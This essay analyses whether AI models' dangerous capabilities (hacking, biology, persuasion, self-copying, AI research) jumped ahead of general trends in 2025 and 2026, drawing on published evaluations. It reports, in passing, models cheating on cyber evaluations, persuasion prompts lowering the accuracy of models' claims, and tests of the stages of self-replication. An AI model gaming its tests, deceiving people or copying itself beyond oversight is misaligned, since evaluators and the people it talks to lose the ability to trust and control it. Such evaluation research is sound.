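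Knowledge of one subject seems to contribute little to performance in others. Removing medicine or weapons-related biology had almost no effect on other subjects, so models evidently don't need those facts to answer questions about law or physics. The boundaries for graduate-level science and professional knowledge barely moved while the one for hard maths rose, which suggests that better maths training did little to improve models' knowledge of other subjects.

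The filtering experiments show that physics doesn't depend on medicine, but they don't rule out that adding a large amount of medical reasoning could improve a model's reasoning about physics. They could also miss small effects. O'Brien and colleagues tried four combinations of filters, and the average general score ranged from 55.5% to 57.9%, with three of the four above the unfiltered model's. A one-point change in some unrelated skill would be hard to see against differences of that size.

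Spillover can also be strange. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their unfiltered model multiple-choice practice, its score rose by nearly 10 points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage and offers no options. Its MMLU score fell by 2 points, even though MMLU is multiple-choice and the practice questions came from MMLU's training material. The lightly filtered model showed the same pattern. In another experiment, they trained filtered models on biology papers that an AI model had rewritten to be false. They expected this to make the models worse at the biology questions, but it often made them better. They suspect that the false papers taught the models enough vocabulary to pick up on clues in the test.

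The difference between methods and knowledge may also explain why some gaps close quickly and others don't. Training on 30 million to 200 million tokens of practice questions erased the lead of newer models on MMLU and GSM8K. Training on a larger quantity of biology papers did not restore the knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues had filtered out. The two experiments used different models and different kinds of text, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the pattern holds more widely, skills that require specialized facts should depend heavily on whether the developer included those facts, while skills that require patient problem-solving could improve through training aimed at something else.

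### What an outsider can see

These gains barely show up in training compute. The maths training that raised older models' GSM8K scores by 22 points used about 200 million tokens. For a model already trained on a trillion tokens, that adds about 0.02% to training compute, far less than the uncertainty in any outside estimate of a company's compute. Filtering is nearly as hard to detect, since even the most compute-intensive version in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

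General indices are not much better, since a gain on a single test raises them only slightly, and a gain in a domain that no test covers doesn't show up at all. A model with ordinary general scores could be unusually capable in one dangerous domain because of targeted training, or close to useless in it because of data filtering.

Lists of data sources can mislead too. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from its English training documents because a few of them quoted French phrases. Developers also rarely publish enough detail for anyone to check what their data contains. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering dangerous material from their data, but none explained precisely what they removed, how much of it there was or how they judged the result.

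Outsiders can still test a model in the domain and compare its score with what its general ability would predict. A score much higher than predicted reveals an off-trend gain but not its cause. Changing the format of the questions can show whether the model has learned the subject or only the test, as it did with ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. The most informative check is to give two models the same practice before comparing them, but this requires fine-tuning both, which companies often don't allow for their most capable models. Outsiders therefore depend largely on what companies disclose to learn whether Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview specifically for cyber tasks, or whether a company has trained a model to persuade.

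## Did cyber capabilities follow the general trend or break from it?

Cyber capabilities broke from their own trend in 2026, probably twice. The first break came in April with Claude Mythos Preview, though critics dispute its size. The second came with GPT-6 Astra, although that model's general index score stayed close to trend. Cyber is the best-measured dangerous capability, and many of the measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, often before their release.

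### AISI's cyber time horizon

AISI measures time horizons for hacking much as METR does for software. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. Task times come from timing experts on more than a third of the tasks and from expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 80% horizons, measured with at most 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

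The token limit makes old and new models comparable, but it also lowers scores. Without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. Newer models also gain more from a large token budget, so the limit probably hides some of their progress. AISI later found that raising such limits changes how fast the best models seem to improve, so a doubling time measured with one budget may not hold for another.

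In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year, counting from the first reasoning models in late 2024. Leaving out any single model moves the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software results for the same period. Until February, hacking seems to have improved at about the same pace as software engineering in general.

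Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were then well above both of AISI's trend lines. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was nearly five doublings short of eight hours, a gap that would have taken about 23 months to close at the faster rate. Just over six months after Sonnet 4.5's release, Anthropic gave its partners a version of Mythos Preview that completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt, and also completed the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

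Those near-perfect results also make it impossible to say how far above the trend the two models are. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the tasks can't show where either model would start to fail. Six tasks is also a small sample. A model that could do 80% of all such tasks would have about a one in four chance of being able to do all six. AISI timed experts on only a few of these long tasks, so the times for the others are estimates that could be wrong. AISI therefore declined to say whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

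Scores on hard single tasks show a less dramatic gain. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported a success rate of 73% for Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a slightly later comparison in which GPT-5.5 scored 71%, Mythos Preview 69%, GPT-5.4 52% and Claude Opus 4.7 49%. The two leaders' advantage of about 20 points is a large gain, but on tasks that other recent models already completed about half the time.

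Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks, which are among the easier ones, rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

### From most of an attack to all of it

Real attacks require many steps in a row, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must take over from start to finish. The best known is The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company network with weak defences. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

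The average number of steps completed rose gradually, from 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Full completions went from none to 3 in 10 attempts. AISI then tested a copy of Mythos Preview saved later in training, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. This later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a harder range that simulates an industrial control system.

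| Model | Full completions, The Last Ones | Full completions, Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

AISI first reported 2 completions out of 10 for GPT-5.5 and later reported 3.

Completing the attack requires getting past every step, which explains much of the contrast between the average number of steps completed and the completion rate. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting past each step and stops at its first failure. An average of 16 steps would then correspond to completing the attack about 21% of the time, and an average of 22 steps to about 46%, so raising the average by just over a third would more than double the completion rate. Both actual completion rates were lower than these estimates, perhaps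 because the later steps are harder, but ten attempts are too few to be sure.

Small samples make the jump look more clear-cut than it was. A model that could complete the attack a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of failing all ten attempts, so Opus 4.6's zero completions don't prove that it lacked the ability. *How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical post from May 2026, points out that Opus 4.6 completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt. The rise from 3 to 6 completions between the two versions of Mythos Preview is also weak evidence of improvement. If the versions were equally good, the later one would still beat the earlier by at least that much nearly one time in five. The later version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

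The later version had the same name as the one AISI had already tested, so a developer who kept relying on the April result would have underestimated the model. The tests could also overstate a model's ability, because the ranges had no defenders watching the network and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a success may not always show the intended skill.

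### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI tried to put these and other results on one scale, the Cyber-ECI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The Cyber-ECI combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks using a modified version of the method behind the general index. Nearly all the benchmarks test attacking skills, mostly the ability to exploit software weaknesses, and only one focuses on defence.

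Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the linear trend in cyber scores since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. These figures compare the models only with past cyber scores, so by themselves they don't show whether either model was better at hacking than expected from its general ability.

The index improves on counting completed attacks because it estimates how steeply scores rise on each benchmark, so a model shouldn't get a large lead just because it passed the midpoint of a steep curve. But these estimates are least reliable for new benchmarks on which few models have been tested. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from two of these, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, along with AISI's ranges and an older Anthropic test. If the cyber index overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, as Ho and colleagues thought the general index did,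 then models that do well on them will score too high.

ExploitGym contains 898 real software flaws, but its developers estimated that only 60% to 70% of them allow the kind of exploit the test requires. Epoch therefore treated 65% as a perfect score. It found that any ceiling of at least 50% gave much the same result, so this choice doesn't explain the jump.

Epoch AI's cyber index can't show whether cyber capabilities are improving faster than other domains over the long run. Epoch warns in *Domain-specific ECI* that it scales every domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. If hacking ability had grown twice as fast as general ability for three years, each point on the cyber scale would cover twice as much ability, and the two lines would still rise together. The index can still reveal one-off jumps, because a model that was suddenly much better at hacking than its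 predecessors would stand out. Epoch has since expanded the index to include 34 cyber benchmarks beyond those in the general index, which should make it less dependent on any one test.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then work out how to use it. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap forward at both. Epoch found strong support only for the second, called exploit development.

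Besides the benchmark scores, Epoch cites Anthropic's own tests on real software. Earlier models could rarely turn a known flaw into control over what a program does, while Mythos Preview often could. On CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 17%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark succeeded in none.

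The evidence on vulnerability discovery is more ambiguous. Epoch counted newly published flaws of high or critical severity from 21 organizations and found 142% more than the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% more in May, just after Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also promised those partners up to $100 million of free use through Project Glasswing to look for flaws in their own software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget.

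Some evidence suggests that other AI tools could have found similar flaws. The security startup AISLE claims that even small, freely available models can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already scanned their code with several AI tools before Anthropic's Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that earlier tools were already very good at this work. But Mythos Preview would also have found little if curl had few flaws left, so the result is weak evidence of how the models compare on less thoroughly checked code.

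A test by the security company XBOW supports the opposite conclusion. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6 in XBOW's test, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. XBOW described its precision as unprecedented for the number of tokens used. Because the test compared the models directly, a surge in spending is a poor explanation for the difference, although the result comes from one company's own test.

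Mythos Preview therefore probably improved at finding flaws, but nobody has shown a jump as clear as the one in exploiting them. Skill at exploiting flaws also helps with finding them, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch thinks this is one reason Mythos Preview raised relatively few false alarms. Fewer false alarms leave human experts with less to check, which could make a large practical difference even if the model recognized no more flaws than before.

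### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

*How good is Mythos?* reached a very different conclusion from Epoch's. For each cyber test with enough past results, it fitted a trend to the best scores before Mythos Preview and calculated how many months ahead of that trend the new model was. The pooled estimate was 0.75 months, and even the 90th percentile was only 2.6 months. GPT-5.5 was slightly further ahead, at 1.4 months.

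The two analyses reach different conclusions partly because they used different versions of the model. The May post relied on AISI's first set of results. Epoch agrees that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, but says the version released to partners in April was much stronger.

*How good is Mythos?* and Epoch also used different tests. *How good is Mythos?* treated CyberGym, which covers about 1,500 past software flaws, as the strongest evidence against a large jump. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it, almost exactly as the trend predicted, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, in which case a much stronger model could score only slightly higher. ExploitBench and ExploitGym left far more room for higher scores, but their results came out later, so only Epoch could use them.

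The post also took the median across tests, so a leap on one or two of them would barely have changed the result. The median is a sensible protection against a faulty benchmark, but it could hide a real leap if only a few tests were hard enough to reveal one.

Epoch's estimate is the better guide to the model that partners received because it uses that version and harder tests. Its exact figure of seven months is less reliable, since few models had been tested on the new benchmarks. The critics have a stronger case about GPT-5.5, which Epoch also puts only slightly ahead of trend. According to the May post, GPT-5.5 cost a fifth to a quarter as much per token as Mythos Preview, so someone with a fixed budget might have achieved more with it.

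### Was the jump specific to cyber?

Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview for these cyber skills. If so, the skills must have come from training aimed at something else, and we might expect the model's general scores to have jumped as well.

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, a measure of general ability, using different benchmarks. *How good is Mythos?* estimated that Mythos Preview was 5 to 7 months ahead of the trend line through Anthropic's earlier models on this version. By that measure, a 7-month lead in cyber would not be unusual. On the public index, however, the post estimated a lead of only 1 to 2 months.

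| Measure | Lead over trend | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-ECI (Epoch AI) | 7 months | 3 to 13 |
| Cyber tests, pooled (*How good is Mythos?*) | 0.75 months | up to 2.6 |
| Anthropic's index, Anthropic models only | 5 to 7 months | not given |
| Public ECI, estimated from Epoch's benchmarks | 1 month | −1 to 3.7 |
| Public ECI, with some benchmarks replaced or added | 2 months | 0.3 to 4.5 |

Most of the gap between the two general measures arises because their trends are drawn from different models. In the post, Anthropic's score converts to about 161 on the public scale, which is 1.6 months ahead of the trend for all companies. The same result looks like a much larger jump on Anthropic's chart because Anthropic's earlier models were behind the best competing models, so part of the bend is Anthropic catching up.

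Epoch's cyber trend also covers models from all companies, so the fair comparison is between Mythos Preview's lead of 7 months in cyber and its lead of 1 or 2 months in general ability. Cyber gained more by that measure, but the ranges overlap, so the difference could be smaller than it looks. The public figures also use published scores for Mythos Preview, which few people could use. All the other models are dated from their general release, and a later date for Mythos Preview would shrink both leads.

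Coding results help explain how cyber capabilities could gain more without explicit training. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, Mythos Preview was about 3 months ahead of trend. Hacking requires many of the same skills, such as reading unfamiliar code and continuing after failed attempts. Coding practice that improved these skills could well improve hacking too, just as training in step-by-step reasoning carried over to exercises that developers probably never used in training.

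But the coding evidence isn't strong. Anthropic's own check estimated a 42% chance that a typical solution on SWE-bench Pro was memorized, so either some of that lead comes from familiarity with the problems or the check is unreliable. AISI found that adding Mythos Preview to METR's software results shortened the doubling time only slightly, from 4.2 months to 4.0. That suggests a modest gain in software overall, though METR's tasks were close to the limit of what they could measure.

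The word "explicitly" also leaves room for doubt. A company could train a model on ordinary programming problems that include security flaws without regarding this as cyber training, and only Anthropic knows what was in the training data.

The similar results for GPT-5.5 make it less likely that a single secret method at Anthropic accounts for the whole advance, since two companies reached the top of AISI's cyber tasks within weeks of each other. AISI also found that two openly available models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models had 4 to 7 months earlier, a shorter lag than in 2025. If open models match Mythos Preview after a similar delay, its skills were probably within reach of general progress. AISI cautions that its finding covers progress only up to February 2026 and can't be used to predict whether open models will reproduce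 the later jumps.

### GPT-6 Astra and the test that was meant to last

Anthropic's progress slowed with its next model, Mythos 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic described it as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. It scored 37% on CyScenarioBench, compared with Mythos Preview's 29%. By July, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

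OpenAI's next model brought another large gain. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) reported that, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it confirmed that the model met its Critical threshold, which is defined in a later section.

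Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), up from 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol, one generation earlier.

Old benchmarks can exaggerate such gains. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's published figures, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. The model may have learned about the old flaws from its training data, though the new version may also be harder for other reasons. ExploitBench was one of the tests used to estimate Mythos Preview's 7-month lead, so that estimate could be too high if Mythos Preview had learned more about the old flaws than earlier models had.

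AISI's hardest test, Zero Energy, is less open to this objection. AISI spent five months building this simulated company network, which has stronger protections than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the numbers as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one more run cut short by a technical fault, and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

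GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes in a row would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 76%. Yet on the general index, it scored only 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, equivalent to about three and a half months of progress at the recent rate. This is the clearest known case of a dangerous capability going from failure to reliable success while general progress stayed on trend.

A finer measure would probably show more gradual progress. Zero Energy counts only complete success, and GPT-5.6 Sol could already nearly complete the easier network attack and solve some of Irregular's challenges. It may have been near the point where a small improvement in ability greatly raises the success rate. However, AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools in ways it had not observed on its earlier ranges, which makes it less likely that they were only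 slightly more reliable at each step.

The test was also easier than AISI intended. A configuration mistake gave the models access to internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details. Automated defences were running, but no security team was watching the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also reports that AISI had switched off one standard protection for technical reasons, that the software lacked recent updates, and that the network was small and unusually simple. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards.

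These problems weaken claims about how the models would do against a real company, but they affect the comparison between generations less, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed. AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so nobody knows whether Anthropic's latest models would have solved it too.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers the advance significant despite the limits. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

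AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two did the first time AISI used it. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, adds that AISI had kept raising its forecasts of cyber progress during the year and that progress still exceeded them. AISI has tested more models on these tasks than almost anyone, so its mistake is strong evidence that trends in earlier results were a poor guide to when a complete attack would become possible.

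AISI now says it has no evidence that the acceleration will slow, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. It can't measure the new pace precisely, because its time-horizon tasks were already too easy in May and both Astra models have a perfect record on Zero Energy. The newer model completes that attack faster and at lower cost, which success rates alone don't show. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

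## How have biology, persuasion and AI research capabilities moved against the general trend?

For cyber capabilities, AISI and Epoch AI could compare new models with a trend across many earlier ones. The evidence on biology, persuasion and AI research is thinner and is measured in units that are hard to compare, such as scores relative to experts, shifts in opinion and speedups. Models' biology scores have risen steadily past experts' scores, but novices in the largest laboratory trial got no significant benefit from using the models. Persuasiveness grows slowly with training compute and can jump with post-training. AI research skills seem to have improved fastest, though most of the figures come from Anthropic's reports about its own models.

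### Biology scores and the expert baseline

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) asks about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, but excludes explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts developed the 279 questions, yet experts scored only 21.1% on the 107 that don't require an image. A model could therefore score twice as high as the experts and still answer most of those 107 questions incorrectly.

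The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the best public record of change over time, covering models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI asked models and people with PhDs or similar experience more than 280 open-ended biology questions, and the people scored 38%. Models scored about 40% below that baseline in 2022 (roughly 23%), and the best scored about 60% above it by 2025 (roughly 61%).

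The first model to beat the experts appeared at the start of 2024, and scores kept rising afterwards. That date depends on how well the experts happened to do. If they had scored 50%, equally capable models would have passed them later.

In AISI's protocol tests, gradual improvement similarly produces a milestone. A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AISI used AI graders to score models' protocols from 1 to 10, where anything below 5 lacks at least one essential component. A rise from 4 to 5 therefore takes a model's protocols from useless to usable, though it is no larger than a rise from 3 to 4. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of them work.

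Advice on failed experiments also improved quickly. The first model to outperform experts at this appeared in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every leading model that AISI tested could do so. The best scored about 83%, almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%. When the questions included photographs, such as a picture of a contaminated dish, models gave far worse advice than a PhD student until shortly before mid-2025, when they first beat the experts. This is the closest AISI's biology results come to an abrupt gain. It may have come late because a model must both read the picture correctly and know the laboratory work.

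Models lagged behind in one skill, designing plasmids, which are small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the DNA sequences they needed but struggled to complete a design, sometimes joining the sequences in the wrong order.

AISI didn't compare these scores with a general capability index, so we can't tell from them whether biology improved faster or slower than general ability. We would expect a steady rise if models learn biology along with everything else in their training text, though a developer can prevent that by filtering biology out.

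### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models that answer questions better than a biologist can also help beginners do biology. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to catch dangerous requests.

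The participants had five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of these formed the core series of steps: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The researchers set the goals but supplied no protocols, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence, a difference far too small to suggest that AI had any effect. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered people or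 more than doubled their chances.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit to people attempting the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result if AI doubled the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from these models but only weak evidence against a modest one.

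Completing a sequence also depends on its hardest part. Suppose 12% of people can do both of the other core tasks, with or without AI, and that this is unrelated to their skill at growing cells. Raising success at growing cells from 55.3% to 68.8% would then raise completion of the whole sequence from 6.6% to 8.3%, or about one more person in a group of 77.

Many participants struggled most with assembling DNA. The models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. AISI saw a similar weakness when it asked models to design plasmids.

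Hong and colleagues suggest that tests overstate how useful models are to beginners because experts write the questions. An expert's question already contains the relevant details in technical language. A beginner may not notice that the cells look wrong, know how to describe the problem, or recognize a bad answer. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed a model an image. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that written instructions don't.

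The models did help with the parts of the work that most resemble a test. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one, the last step of assembling DNA. AISI found that when the task was only to write instructions, non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. So far, models have improved people's ability to plan an experiment much more clearly than their ability to carry one out.

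AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Heavier use may not explain their success, because keen participants might ask more questions and also work more carefully. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used the models and their success at growing cells, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

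The models in the trial are also out of date. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only on day 28. GPT-6 Astra scores 16 points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's general index, which is more than a year of progress at the recent rate. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

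A single trial also can't show a trend. A 5% success rate could mean that AI hardly helps with this kind of work. It could also be a point on the flat early part of a sigmoid whose midpoint comes later than that for written tests, in which case a somewhat better model might make a large difference.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion directly, by recording how far people's opinions moved after a conversation. Nearly 77,000 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models and rated their agreement with a policy before and after. The researchers compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

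The study separates the effect of a model's scale from the effect of how developers train and instruct it. The researchers gave identical post-training to open models spanning a wide range of training compute, so that differences in persuasiveness would mostly reflect scale. They also tested commercial models as their developers had trained them, and tried several ways of making models more persuasive.

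| Change | Extra shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the training compute, identical post-training | 1.83 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.50 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
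| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.43 |

The gains from scale are gradual and fit a straight line against the logarithm of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, scale alone would add about 1.1 points a year.

Post-training can have a much larger effect. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them came from what OpenAI did after the initial stage of training. The formula for compute-equivalent gain equates that difference to about 160 times the training compute, or roughly three years of growth at the recent rate. OpenAI achieved it in under eight months. The multiple is very uncertain, because the 95% interval for the effect of scale gives a range of about 40 to 1,900. Even a multiple of 40 would be a large off-trend gain for an update to an existing model.

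General ability was a poor predictor of which commercial model would persuade best. GPT-4.5 led GPT-4o on Epoch's original index by the equivalent of about seven months of progress, yet it shifted opinions by 10.5 points, compared with 11.8 for the newer GPT-4o. (The index score may belong to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which would weaken the comparison.) Across commercial models, ten times more compute was associated with a gain of only 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85). The *Frontier AI Trends Report* says persuasiveness increases with scale in these models too, which is a stronger claim than that estimate supports.

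A small model can catch up in persuasiveness when a second model chooses between its replies. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn, Llama 3.1 8B wrote at least 12 replies and the trained model picked one. This made Llama as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, which had used about 50 times as much training compute. The researchers conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show that a small model can do this without help from a large one.

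Most of the successful methods worked by adding information. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Strategies such as appealing to a person's moral values did worse than telling the model to be persuasive. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

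### AI against expert persuaders

These experiments compare models with each other, but a dangerous-capability threshold for persuasion might well refer to human ability. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with several groups of people in text conversations about UK policies, with cash bonuses for the most persuasive.

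Random members of the public shifted opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. AI beat the members of the public by 8.2 points and the debaters by 4.6, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, study its instructions and see what it would have written in their place. This didn't make them significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. Normally, the AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI's messages to about 55 words and delayed them by 92 seconds, it did no better than the coached debaters.

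The advantage over experts therefore depends heavily on how much a model can write in a short time. Fast writing isn't new, and no general capability index measures it. A model also needs enough knowledge to fill long messages with relevant claims, and that knowledge improves with general ability. But its speed could have put it ahead of human experts without any recent leap in skill, and it might have no advantage if it had to communicate at a human pace.

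AI also did better at getting people to act. After a conversation, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new decision about donating. These results weaken the case that one conversation with a persuasive model does lasting harm, though people may talk to AI systems many times.

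These results don't show when AI overtook expert persuaders or how quickly. The researchers cite earlier studies in which AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, but those studies used different methods. We also can't infer a trend from the 2025 and 2026 experiments, because in the later ones the debaters chose the issues and the control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated subject.

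### Copying itself

AISI also tests skills that a model would need to copy itself onto new computers, such as passing identity checks at a financial service or buying computing power. Its test suite, RepliBench, has 20 tasks, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

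This is a fast rise, but software skills in general rose about as fast. On AISI's software tasks that take a person at least an hour, the success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. Copying software onto a computer and keeping it running requires much the same abilities as other programming work, so there is little reason to think that self-replication departed from the general trend.

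The average also hides how much performance varied between stages. Models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled at the late ones, copying themselves onto a new machine and staying there. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of two early stages and 30% of the time at each of two late ones. Its average is 60%, but it completes all four stages only 7% of the time. If the late stages also reached 90%, the average would rise by half, while the completion rate would rise ninefold, to 66%. Complete self-replication could therefore become much more common after a fairly ordinary rise in the average.

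The tasks are also simplified versions of real actions, and a real attempt would have to go unnoticed. AISI had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves.

### AI research at Anthropic

The most dramatic numbers about AI research come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). All of its numbers in this part are self-reported unless otherwise noted. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

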